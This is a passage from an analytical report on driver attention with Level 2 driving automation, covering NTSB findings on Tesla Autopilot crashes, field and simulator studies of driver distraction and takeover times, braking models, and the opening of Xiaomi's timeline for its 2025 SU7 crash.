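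Shortening the timer helps with long lapses, but not with one that begins a few seconds before the hazard. Tesla's limit at 90 mph is 10 seconds, long enough for a car to travel a quarter of a mile. A warning tied to the road ahead could in principle do better, and in June 2018 Tesla added an immediate alert for when the system detects unusual lane lines and no hands on the wheel. The NTSB could not say whether this would have prevented the Mountain View crash. The alert depends on the car detecting unusual lane lines, and Autosteer had steered into the gore without giving any sign of a problem.

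### Misuse and inattention

The Mountain View crash is the clearest case of deliberate misuse in the four investigations. The driver had probably chosen to play a game while the car drove, as he had on other days that week. Investigators had phone logs and data traffic as evidence, in addition to his failure to respond. They also described the Culver City driver as distracted.

At Williston, investigators found that the driver was inattentive but could not determine why. He had no alcohol or other drugs in his blood, and they found no evidence that he was fatigued or had been using any of his devices, though crash damage made the examination of his phone and one laptop inconclusive. They inferred inattention from his failure to react to a truck in plain view. They inferred overreliance on Autopilot from his long periods with no hands on the wheel and his use of the system on unsuitable roads.

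Inattention is the most natural explanation, but other explanations fit the same data. The driver may have been looking at a screen, or his mind may have wandered while he faced the road. He may also have seen the truck and mistakenly believed that Autopilot would brake for it. These possibilities call for different remedies. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes might catch the first, but it would struggle with the second and do nothing about the third. At Delray Beach, too, the driver's lack of evasive action does not show what he was doing.

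This limits what we can learn from the crashes about the dispute between Bainbridge and Parasuraman over whether people fail at monitoring even when it is their only task, or only when they have another. Mountain View fits Parasuraman's view, since a driver who had twice caught the same fault missed it when he probably had a game to attend to. It also shows that people can miss a failure they have seen before. Williston would support Bainbridge if the driver had only been watching the road, but nobody knows whether he was. The NTSB's Williston report cites Parasuraman's 1993 experiment, among other work, for the general claim that people are poor at monitoring automation, but the experiment supports that claim only for people who also have other tasks.

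### Whose job is it to keep the driver engaged?

Tesla put the responsibility on the driver. Before anyone could use Autosteer for the first time, Tesla showed a message on the car's screen describing it as a driver assistance feature that "does not make your vehicle autonomous". Tesla told drivers to use Autosteer only if they would pay attention, keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over at any time. The Model X manual contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limitations. These instructions and warnings match the definition of Level 2, and the NTSB agreed that supervising the system is the driver's job.

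The NTSB argued that making drivers responsible for paying attention does not ensure that they do. If the system is safe only with an attentive driver, then the driver's attention is part of the system, and the manufacturer should design for the foreseeable case in which that attention lapses. Hart added that very few owners read the manual and that the name "Autopilot" could lead people to think the car was doing everything. He wrote that pilots know they still have a crucial role when the autopilot is on, but the public may not.

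The dispute extended to where drivers could use the system. The NTSB distinguishes between soft constraints, which are instructions to the driver, and hard constraints, which the car enforces. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, meaning roads that traffic joins and leaves by ramps, but the software let drivers switch it on wherever it could detect lane markings. The software used map data to distinguish between types of road, but only to adjust settings such as the maximum speed. It classed the Williston highway as a "preferred" road and allowed up to 90 mph there, even though side roads and driveways opened directly onto it. Autopilot could not reliably detect crossing traffic. A hard constraint limiting it to roads without such traffic would have prevented its use on the highways at both Williston and Delray Beach.

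In September 2017 the NTSB sent two recommendations to six manufacturers of Level 2 cars: BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Tesla, Volkswagen and Volvo. It asked them to build in safeguards that restrict Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for (H-17-41), and to find better ways to sense the driver's engagement and alert drivers who are not engaged (H-17-42). The NTSB mentioned alternatives to measuring steering-wheel torque, including the head-tracking camera in the 2018 Cadillac CT6, but did not prescribe a technology. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that manufacturers had built in the safeguards (H-17-38).

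By February 2020, all six manufacturers except Tesla had officially responded to H-17-42. Tesla had told investigators about its shorter alert times and other changes, which it said were meant to improve engagement. But the NTSB classified both recommendations to Tesla as "Open—Unacceptable Response", meaning it still wanted the action and found the response inadequate. H-17-38, addressed to NHTSA, already had the same classification. Tesla also told the NTSB that its cars in Europe were designed to meet the United Nations limits there, so the longer intervals in American cars were not technically necessary.

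NHTSA had reached a different conclusion about Williston when it closed its inquiry in January 2017. It had identified no defect in Autopilot or the emergency braking and no incident in which they had failed to perform as designed, but it reserved the right to act later. NHTSA and the NTSB largely agreed about what the car had done but disagreed about whether a system that works as designed can still be unsafe because of how people predictably use it. In 2020 the NTSB called NHTSA's approach to automated vehicles "misguided" because it relied on waiting for problems to occur.

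After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB made four new recommendations to NHTSA. H-20-1 was to extend NHTSA's rating tests of forward-collision avoidance to common obstacles such as crossing vehicles and roadside safety hardware. H-20-2 was to evaluate whether Autopilot's limitations, foreseeable misuse and availability on unsuitable roads posed an unreasonable risk, and to use NHTSA's enforcement powers if it found a defect. H-20-3 was to work with SAE International on performance standards for driver monitoring that would minimise disengagement, prevent complacency and account for foreseeable misuse. H-20-4 was to require new Level 2 cars to meet those standards. The NTSB also asked phone manufacturers to lock distracting functions by default while a vehicle is moving. Leaving this to drivers had not worked well. In a survey after Apple introduced its optional driving mode, only about one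 in five iPhone owners had set it to come on automatically.

In March 2026, the United States still had no driver-monitoring standards for Level 2 cars. That month, the NTSB classified the status of earlier recommendations to the Department of Transportation, NHTSA and SAE International, but not of any it had made to Tesla.

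## Where drivers look when the car steers: road studies, 2017 to 2026

The early Autopilot crashes left detailed records of drivers' hands but almost none of where they were looking. Researchers have filled part of that gap with naturalistic driving studies, which use cameras to record people on ordinary trips. Most found that drivers look away for longer, or do more with their hands, when the car is steering. A large MIT study found that drivers nonetheless handled every difficult situation in time. Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things.

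Endsley, who had explained the out-of-the-loop problem as a loss of situation awareness, drove a Tesla Model S for six months and published a record of her experiences in 2017. Her situation awareness sometimes improved with the automation on, but it also varied more. She was confused at times about which mode the car was in, and found that the automation left her susceptible to distraction. We can't judge how common these problems are from her record alone, because she was a single driver and an expert looking for them.

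### What the cameras measure

A glance is one unbroken look at one area, such as the road ahead, a mirror or the driver's lap. Trained coders usually mark where each glance starts and ends in video of the driver, although Morando, Victor and Dozza used an automatic eye tracker for *A reference model for driver attention in automation* (2019). Researchers can then calculate the average length of a glance, the share of time the driver spends looking away from the road, and the long-glance tail, which is the proportion of off-road glances longer than some limit. The usual limit is two seconds, the longest single glance that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car electronics recommend.

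Suppose that two drivers each look away from the road ten times in a minute. The first takes ten glances of 1 second, and the second takes nine of 0.6 seconds and one of 4.6 seconds. Both average 1 second per glance and look away for 10 seconds in total. Now suppose that the car ahead brakes hard at a random moment in that minute, leaving 3 seconds to act, and that a driver needs 1.5 seconds to react after looking up. Either driver can keep looking away for up to 1.5 seconds after the braking starts and still react in time. The first driver will always look up soon enough, but the second has about a 5 percent chance of being too late, because the braking might start in the first 3.1 seconds of the long glance.

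Measuring only long glances away from the road can also be misleading. According to the NTSB, the driver's last three glances at the car's screen before the 2024 San Antonio crash each lasted less than two seconds, but he looked at the road too briefly between them to notice a stopped car.

Some studies record secondary tasks, such as eating or using a phone, instead of where the driver looks. Coders can often see these tasks even when sunglasses or darkness hide the driver's eyes. But a secondary task is weaker evidence of inattention than gaze is, because a driver can hold a phone while watching the road.

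### Longer glances with Autopilot on

Gaspar and Carney (2019) had ten people drive a Model S for a week on their daily commute along a busy interstate and told them to use Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable with. According to the NTSB's summary, both the average and maximum lengths of drivers' glances away from the road were greater with Autopilot on than in manual driving.

In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) examined whether attention fades the longer Autopilot is on. They recorded 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways and aligned the video with the moments when drivers switched Autopilot on and off. Immediately after drivers switched it on, glances downwards and to the centre of the dashboard rose above 18 percent, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32 percent.

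Among the theories of the 1980s and 1990s, Bainbridge's argument about vigilance doesn't explain so quick a change, because it concerned people whose attention gives out after half an hour or so of watching. A driver who looks down as soon as the car takes over the steering seems to be deciding, whether or not the driver thinks of it that way, to give some attention to something else.

A companion paper, *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021), used 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off in non-emergencies. According to ScienceAlert, 22 percent of the glances the researchers singled out lasted more than two seconds with Autopilot on, compared with 4 percent with it off. Drivers were also more likely to look at their mirrors and side windows when driving manually. A driver who has stopped checking the mirrors may not know whether the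 next lane is free, even when looking at the road rather than a phone.

The two samples are small, and all 26 people drove Teslas. But the difference in the tail of the distribution is large, and the tail matters most in the example above.

### Four weeks with a new car

If drivers become complacent because a system keeps working, their attention should decline over weeks of use. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research body, looked for this decline with MIT's AgeLab. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent each of ten volunteers a Volvo S90 for a month. The car had adaptive cruise control, which drivers could use on its own, and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that adds lane centering and requires hands on the wheel. The researchers counted a driver as disengaged if they were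 handling electronics or had both hands off the wheel.

In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, Reagan said that drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. With cruise control alone, disengagement stayed about the same as in manual driving or lower. This fits the idea that handing over the steering as well as the speed frees people to do other things.

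In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) from the same team added two more groups and analysed 29 drivers over about 8,600 miles on limited-access roads. Group A were the drivers from the 2021 study, so the two studies are not independent evidence. The table gives the percentage of time drivers spent on any visual-manual task, a category that covers using phones and the car's controls, eating, grooming and reaching for things.

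| Group and weeks | Hours with Pilot Assist | Manual driving | Cruise control only | Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 12.1% | 7.6% | 5.7% |
| A, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 16.8% | 9.8% | 18.8% |
| B, weeks 1–2 | 2.4 | 12.8% | 14.7% | 7.4% |
| B, weeks 3–4 | 0.6 | 9.6% | 16.3% | 24.7% |
| C, weeks 1–2 | 18.0 | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% |
| C, weeks 3–4 | 7.9 | 18.7% | 17.9% | 33.7% |

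Groups A and B spent a smaller share of their time on other activities with Pilot Assist than without it in the first fortnight, and a larger share in the second, as would be expected if drivers were becoming complacent. But group B used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in the second fortnight, so its 24.7 percent amounts to roughly nine minutes. Nearly all of that was eating, grooming and similar activities, so one or two long meals could account for the increase. The group's use of electronics with Pilot Assist fell.

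Group C supplied most of the data. From the start, its drivers were busy with something else about a third of the time, roughly twice as much as when they drove manually. By then, Volvo dealers had updated the software twice, first to make the lane centering less prone to drop out and later to make the hands-on-wheel warning more insistent. The researchers had also begun recruiting people by their highway mileage and changed the training to emphasise the systems' benefits. Any of these changes could explain why group C differed from the other groups. The journal version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), calls group C's early distraction unexpected and suggests that driving a lot on roads where the system works well may bring it on sooner.

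The one-third figure is also less alarming than it sounds because, across all their driving, group C's drivers held a phone 9 percent of the time but manipulated one only 0.5 percent of the time. The coders did not record glances, so nobody knows how often drivers looked at the phones they were holding.

IIHS's public summary, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), says that all three groups did distracting things more often with Pilot Assist than without it, which is more than these data support. With each fortnight weighted by its hours, group A did distracting things over the whole month about 11 percent of the time with Pilot Assist and 14 percent in manual driving, and group B about 11 and 12 percent. Only group C was more distracted with the system. Even in the second fortnight, the difference from manual driving in all visual-manual tasks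 combined was statistically significant only for group B. The evidence for driving with both hands off the wheel is firmer in groups A and C, but hands-off driving was still rare, at 6 percent of Pilot Assist time or less.

### Learning the timer

Drivers can also learn how long they can ignore Tesla's wheel check. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) gave 14 people with no experience of partial automation a 2020 Model 3 for a month. The participants drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts to apply force to the wheel. All but 72 ended at the first stage, a flashing light and a message on the central screen.

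First-stage alerts rose from an estimated 262 per 1,000 miles in the first week to 331 in the fourth, or about one every three miles. Alerts that escalated to a sound or beyond fell from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles. Drivers had learned to respond before an alert escalated, and then to go back to what they were doing. By the fourth week, they took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after an alert ended than in the first. In the period from 10 seconds before a first-stage alert to 10 seconds after it, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month, and the share spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 points.

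IIHS's president, David Harkey, blamed the system for teaching drivers that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds". In about 3 percent of alerts, drivers moved the wheel with a knee or another part of the body instead of their hands.

The alerts were poorly matched to attention in other ways. In 52 percent of the first-stage alerts that coders could judge, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel beforehand. The alerts also drew drivers' eyes off the road, mostly to the screen where the message appeared. Drivers looked at the road for 77 percent of the time just before a first-stage alert but only 56 percent during it.

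Four drivers ignored the alerts for so long that the car slowed down and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. This happened 16 times, 12 of them to the same driver. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, which Mueller and colleagues take as a sign that lockouts deter misuse. That seems plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from one driver.

The increase in distraction is also less clear than the increase in alerts. Glances away from the road rose by 9 points over the month, but Mueller and colleagues counted glances at the screen separately, and those fell by 8. Drivers may have spent about as much time looking away as before, but at different things. The study is strong evidence that drivers learn the timing of the alerts, but it covers only the seconds around them, so it can't show how attentive drivers were on the rest of the trip. It also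 has no comparison with manual driving.

### The MIT study that found no lapses

In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Fridman and colleagues at MIT reached the much more reassuring conclusion that drivers maintained "functional vigilance", meaning that they paid enough attention to do the job. The researchers recorded Tesla drivers who used Autopilot for 34.8 percent of their miles, and examined 18,928 times Autopilot was switched off. Coders classed about 8,700 of these as "tricky situations" and judged whether the driver had anticipated the problem or responded to it in time.

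*MIT Study*, Rei's summary on the technology site Slashdot, gives the total distance as 323,384 miles. In its breakdown of tricky situations, drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6 percent and responded quickly in 4.5 percent. The remaining 4.9 percent were classed as "other". No driver responded slowly or missed the problem.

There were no failures in the 8,700 cases, but most of those cases did not test whether a driver could react if the system failed. A driver who switches Autopilot off before a construction zone shows good judgement about the system's limits, but might still not notice if the car drifted towards a barrier without warning. Drivers had to respond in 4.5 percent of the cases, or about 390. When something has not happened in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95 percent confidence, which is 1 in 130 for 390 cases. The real uncertainty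 is larger because many of the cases come from the same drivers.

The way the researchers found their cases also favours attentive drivers. They started from times when Autopilot disengaged, and drivers usually switch it off because they have noticed something. If a driver was looking at a phone while the car drifted over a lane line and came back by itself, Autopilot stayed on and the lapse was not sampled. Lapses that ended in a crash would have been included, but they are rare. The drivers covered about 112,500 miles on Autopilot in total, equal to around eight years of driving for an average American, and most people drive that long without a serious crash.

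The drivers were also volunteers who had chosen to buy an early Tesla, and they may have known its weaknesses better than most people. They got plenty of practice, with at least one tricky situation for every 13 miles on Autopilot. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people monitored automation better when its reliability kept changing. Owners who have to step in several times on a commute have good reason to keep watching, but they have less reason as the system improves. The MIT result may therefore hold for the Autopilot of those years but be a poor guide to a system that goes months without trouble.

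Some critics questioned the researcher's impartiality instead. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* objected that Fridman had set out to learn how such driving can be "safe and enjoyable", and argued that he was biased towards results that favoured Tesla. That may be a reason to check the work carefully, but the selection of cases would be a problem whoever had done the study.

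The MIT result is still good evidence that these owners did not stop supervising, and it is compatible with the longer glances that others recorded. Reagan and colleagues note from earlier research that drivers tend to start a secondary task when they see no threat developing. A driver who looks at a phone on an empty, straight road and puts it down before an interchange will have a worse glance record than a manual driver, but may still catch thousands of foreseeable problems. The danger is that a problem will arise while the driver is looking at the phone.

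Reagan and colleagues also describe two encouraging studies by McDonnell and colleagues, who measured drivers' mental workload on interstates. Drivers new to partial automation had about the same workload with and without it. After six weeks with the cars, their workload was higher with the automation than without, which suggests they had not disengaged mentally. But higher workload doesn't necessarily mean better supervision, since a driver can be mentally busy with something other than supervising the car.

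### Does automation distract drivers, or do distracted drivers switch it on?

Comparing the same driver with the system on and off controls for differences between people, but not for the driver's reasons for switching it on. A driver might spend ten hours a month driving, one of them on the phone. If she gets a car with lane centering, uses it for five of those ten hours and saves all her phone use for them, a naturalistic study would find her on the phone 20 percent of the time with the system on and never with it off, although she uses her phone exactly as much as before.

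If drivers only move their distraction into automated driving, the total share of time they spend distracted, across all driving modes, should stay flat. In the Volvo data, group B's total went from about 12 percent in the first two weeks to 11 percent in the second two, while its figure for Pilot Assist more than tripled. Group C's total went from 23 to 22 percent. Group A's rose from 11 to about 17 percent, but most of the increase came from manual driving. These totals give little sign that Pilot Assist added to distraction over the month. They can't rule out an effect from the first day, because nobody had filmed the drivers in their old cars.

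Morando and colleagues saw a sudden change when drivers switched Autopilot on, but this doesn't show whether Autopilot caused it. One driver may turn the system on in order to read a message. Another may turn it on to relax, find that nothing needs doing, and only then pick up the phone. Video of the two would look much the same. Gaspar and Carney asked drivers to use Autopilot as much as they comfortably could, which weakens the link between wanting to do something else and using the system, but drivers still chose when to use it.

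In a stronger design, the researchers fix the route and decide when the system is on, so what a driver plans to do next can't determine the mode. Reagan and colleagues cite several controlled road trials that found differences in attention between automated and manual driving, depending on how experienced the drivers were. In one, Naujoks and colleagues (2016) found that drivers who already knew adaptive cruise control took on more secondary tasks when they had partial automation. These results make it likely that automation causes some of the inattention. They are weaker evidence of how much it causes, because people following instructions on a set route may not behave as they do on the way to work.

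A better test would be to lend people cars for several months and enable lane centering only on randomly chosen days. Researchers would then compare all driving on enabled days, including stretches where drivers left the system off, with all driving on the other days. None of the field studies described here did this.

The expected harm depends on whether automation adds new distraction or drivers only move their phone use from manual to automated driving. Moving it could reduce harm, because a car that holds its lane and its distance will compensate for many short lapses. Reagan and colleagues accept that a secondary task should be safer with such support, other things being equal, but say that nobody has demonstrated it. If automation adds new distraction, the benefit of that support has to outweigh the extra time spent looking away. In both cases, a driver who is reading a message when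 the car fails to detect a stopped vehicle has to notice the vehicle and take over in the time left.

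## Taking back control: takeover studies and the Xiaomi crash, 2013 to 2026

A driver taking over from automation has to notice that something has changed, look at the road, understand what is happening, choose a response, start braking or steering, and bring the car back under steady control. At motorway speed, the car covers about 33 metres every second. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a systematic review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the interval between a takeover request and the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually count a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal beyond 10 percent as that input. Takeover time therefore leaves out the final step of bringing the car back under steady control. It also depends on a takeover request, which a Level 2 system may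 not give.

### Five seconds or seven

In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) put 32 BMW employees in a driving simulator and gave them a visually demanding task on a screen while the car drove itself at 120 km/h. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it signalled them to take over. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved, revealing a crash that blocked the lane, and the car simultaneously sounded a tone and displayed a takeover request. Half the drivers had five seconds before reaching the crash, and the other half had seven. Another group encountered the same crash while driving manually, without a warning.

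Takeover times averaged 2.1 seconds with the shorter warning and 2.9 seconds with the longer one. Drivers given two extra seconds of warning started later, so they gained only about 1.2 seconds to manoeuvre. The drivers with less time generally drove worse, and three of them made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes.

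Manual drivers with five seconds reacted in 1.2 seconds on average, excluding one who moved before the crash came into view. Their hardest braking or cornering averaged 2.9 metres per second squared, compared with 6.8 for the automated group with the same time. Automated drivers with seven seconds averaged 5.7, even though they had slightly more time left when they began to act than the manual drivers with five. A shortage of time to manoeuvre therefore can't fully explain their harsher driving.

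This comparison tests the prediction that people taking over from automation respond later or less well than people already driving, and the result supports it. But the manual drivers were watching the road while those taking over had been looking at a screen, so the difference combines the effects of automation and distraction. The manual results also come from only 13 people, and the 1.2-second average from four.

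### Why the average misleads

In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but some drivers need much longer. Liang and colleagues note that the averages in the meta-analysis ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and individual drivers vary more than averages do. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports that Eriksson and Stanton (2017) recorded times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in non-critical takeovers.

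Some of this spread comes from the warning. *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control* (Schwarz, Brown and colleagues, 2017) describes a test-track study in which drivers took an average of 2.3 seconds to respond to an urgent alert with no visible threat, and 17 seconds to respond to a staged alert that began by telling them to prepare for manual control. The staged alert came with a countdown, so many drivers may have used the time they had. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, cites an earlier review in which drivers without time pressure took a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than drivers under pressure.

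Surrounding traffic also affects how quickly drivers take over. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), which Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers took 2.6 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation in light traffic added only about 0.2 seconds. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *When Context Dominates* that the type of hazard affected takeovers in a simulator more than secondary tasks did. Drivers made longer and more variable manoeuvres for pedestrians than for crashed vehicles. However, the tasks in these comparisons were conversation and memory exercises, which leave the eyes free, so the results are weak evidence about drivers who are reading a message.

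Takeover times are also skewed, with most drivers responding fairly quickly and a few taking far longer. Suppose nine drivers take over in 2 seconds and a tenth takes 9. If the warning comes five seconds before an obstacle, the tenth driver will hit it before responding, even though the average takeover time is only 2.7 seconds. The average also leaves out people who never respond, since they have no takeover time, unless researchers account for them separately.

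The average also covers only the time until the driver's first input, when the driver may still be far from driving normally. Schwarz and colleagues had 20 people answer trivia questions on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself. After the drivers physically took over, their driving took another 15 to 25 seconds to return to normal.

Liang and colleagues would replace fixed warning times with a time budget that adapts to the driver and the situation:

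time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

In the experiments compared, researchers recommended time budgets that left an average buffer of 6 seconds beyond the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. A longer budget isn't always better, since drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. An adaptive budget also requires the system to identify the problem well in advance, which is feasible for a motorway exit but not for a stopped car that appears when the vehicle in front changes lanes.

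### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested how people handle an obstacle when the car gives no warning. On a Swedish test track, Volvo employees supervised a car that steered itself and followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h for half an hour. The vehicle ahead then swerved, revealing either an inflatable car or a filled garbage bag about three seconds away.

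In the first of three experiments, the researchers gave 30 drivers brief instructions and had the test car brake automatically for an obstacle. Eleven drivers looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time during the half-hour drive, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. In the second experiment, the researchers gave 16 drivers a manual that stressed their duty to supervise, and the drivers got reminders if they looked away too much. None looked away for more than eight seconds. But the car no longer braked for the obstacle, and five of the 16 drivers hit it, even though all five had been looking at the road for the entire five seconds before.

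In the third experiment, 60 drivers had classroom training about a week beforehand on the car's limitations, including the kinds of obstacle it would not handle. Half of them also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Sixteen of the 60 crashed, bringing the total for the second and third experiments to 21 of 76, or 28 percent. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed these 76 drivers in more detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* and found that the hands-on-wheel rule made no difference to how they responded. Some of the drivers who crashed never put their hands on the wheel.

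The researchers' explanation is that drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. Of those who crashed, 95 percent said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act. One driver who hit the bag had been about to steer but thought the car would do it. Victor and colleagues call this an expectation mismatch. The idea draws on predictive processing, which Engström, Bärgman and colleagues apply to driving in *Great expectations*. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and works to reduce the errors in its predictions. A driver whose car has handled everything for half an hour predicts that it will handle the obstacle too. Seeing the obstacle doesn't contradict that prediction, and by the time the car's failure to brake shows that the prediction was wrong, it may be too late to avoid a crash.

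These results are good evidence that a driver can watch the road and hold the wheel without being ready to take over. They also fit Endsley and Kiris's idea that people supervising a machine process information passively, and they make it more plausible that the driver at Williston saw the truck and thought Autopilot would brake for it.

The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the crashes. The researchers asked about trust and expectations after the event, when participants who had just failed to brake might have been looking for a reason. The participants also knew they were in a test, with two staff members in the back seat. Some said hitting the obstacle would probably have been safe, and two of the five who hit it in the second experiment said they had chosen not to intervene. Because no group drove manually, we can't tell how many attentive people would have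 hit the obstacle anyway, though 28 percent seems far too high for ordinary driving.

Drivers' earlier glances were informative, unlike their final ones. Pipkorn and colleagues cite another analysis in which 70 percent of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. A camera might therefore identify many of the drivers at risk if it tracked their glances over more than the last few seconds.

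The second experiment also included an earlier failure. After 15 minutes the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. The drift should have warned all 16 drivers that the car could fail, but five still hit the bag 15 minutes later. This is some evidence that failures after the first can also be dangerous. But the car eventually steered itself back if the driver didn't intervene, which may have taught some drivers that it would correct its own mistakes.

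### What makes a driver start braking

A driver approaching an obstacle sees its image grow, slowly at first and then very quickly. Researchers call this looming. One simple measure of it is:

looming = closing speed ÷ gap

Looming is the inverse of time-to-collision, the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed. A car travelling at 33.3 metres per second (120 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle 167 metres away has a time-to-collision of 5 seconds and a looming of 0.2 per second. At half the distance, the looming is 0.4 per second.

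In the simplest model, the driver brakes when looming passes a threshold. In an evidence-accumulation model, looming adds up from one moment to the next, and the driver brakes when the total reaches a threshold:

evidence now = evidence a moment ago + looming × time elapsed + random noise

The noise represents variation in when the same person reacts. *Knowing When to Move* (2026) covers such models of how people behave in traffic. Wang and Zhou report that looming thresholds and accumulation are both better than a fixed reaction time at describing when drivers start to brake in real rear-end conflicts. They also cite a 2019 review that described accumulation as the most promising account of takeovers, because drivers respond to takeovers much as they do to emergencies in manual driving.

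The accumulation model explains why Gold's drivers responded faster when they had less time. Without noise, if the car approaches a stationary obstacle at a constant speed, the evidence reaches its threshold once the car has covered a fixed proportion of the gap. With a threshold of 0.5, chosen only for illustration, that proportion is 39 percent. A driver who starts five seconds away would brake after 2.0 seconds, and one who starts seven seconds away would brake after 2.8. The averages in Gold's experiment were 2.1 and 2.9 seconds.

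Two averages are a weak test, though, and the model does badly on a longer series. Liang and colleagues list a 2024 experiment in which drivers had 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds to take over and did so in an average of 2.1, 3.0, 3.5 and 3.1 seconds. The same calculation predicts 1.2, 2.8, 4.3 and 5.9 seconds. With plenty of time, people presumably respond to the warning instead of waiting for the obstacle to loom. A silent failure gives no warning, so drivers have to rely more on looming.

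Such a model can account for expectation by counting only the looming that drivers did not expect. A driver who thinks the car is about to brake is not surprised when the gap closes, so the evidence starts to accumulate late. Wang and Zhou tested a related idea on recordings of real driving. They fitted a model to how people brake after a takeover, then used it to calculate how much looming there would have been if a person had been driving just before the takeover. When the actual looming was 0.01 per second higher than the model predicted, the odds that assistance would disengage in the next quarter of a second were about 20 percent higher. But including this difference improved predictions of disengagement only slightly, and the model is an average of many drivers, so it doesn't show what any one driver expected.

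### After the driver takes over

Wang and Zhou's recordings cover 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models. The researchers excluded takeovers in which the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping at a red light, among other cases, leaving 6,206 for analysis. In 65.6 percent of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the assistance disengaged, though typically by less than a tenth of a second.

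In 2,031 of these takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance disengaged. The danger usually peaked after the driver had taken control. In 78.5 percent of these cases, time-to-collision fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time-to-collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

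Physics partly explains this. Time-to-collision keeps falling until the car is slowing, relative to the vehicle ahead, by more than the square of the closing speed divided by the gap. With a closing speed of 10 metres per second and a gap of 30 metres, the driver has to brake at more than 3.3 metres per second squared before time-to-collision starts to rise. Braking takes time to build up, so time-to-collision would probably also keep falling for a moment in an emergency during manual driving. The 78.5 percent therefore doesn't show that automation made these situations worse, but it does suggest that emergency braking should stay available after the driver takes over.

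The researchers also reviewed 749 takeovers they had picked out as critical. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In about 30 percent of those, a vehicle visible in the video was missing from the car's logged data, appeared there late or did not match it. This looks like the perception failure described earlier, but the recordings can't show which component was at fault.

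The sample is large but unusual. The recordings come from openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, which owners can add to an ordinary car. The researchers made some of the recordings themselves, and volunteers contributed others. In about two-thirds of the clips, the car's factory system was driving and openpilot only recorded; in the rest, openpilot was driving. People who install such software and share their data probably know more about its limits than most drivers do. The dataset also contains only takeovers, so it leaves out the times when a driver should have taken over and didn't.

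### How far ahead the driver must start

The distance needed to stop is the distance covered before braking plus the braking distance:

distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A car travelling at 33.4 metres per second, just over 120 km/h, needs about 80 metres to stop under hard braking of 7 metres per second squared. An alert driver who brakes after 1.5 seconds covers about 50 metres before that, for a total of 130 metres. At its original speed the car would cover that distance in 3.9 seconds, so the time budget has to be at least that long. The table repeats the calculation with delays from the takeover studies.

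| Delay before braking | Where the delay comes from | Distance needed | Time budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | Alert driver | 130 m | 3.9 s |
| 2.7 s | Average in the 2019 meta-analysis | 170 m | 5.1 s |
| 3.1 s | Average time to braking with Gold's seven-second warning | 183 m | 5.5 s |
| 6.7 s | Slowest driver in an experiment with a ten-second warning | 303 m | 9.1 s |

A short extra delay in braking greatly increases the speed of impact. If the obstacle is 130 metres away, a driver who brakes after 1.5 seconds just stops in time, while one who brakes after 2.7 seconds hits it at about 85 km/h. Steering around the obstacle can take less distance than braking, but the driver needs somewhere to go and has to check that it's clear.

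### The Xiaomi crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7, an electric car using a Level 2 system, hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in the Chinese province of Anhui and caught fire. Three university students died. Roadworks had closed the car's lane, and barriers diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway. Three days later, Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data:

| Time | What happened, according to Xiaomi |
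|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Driver assistance was switched on, with the car at 116 km/h |
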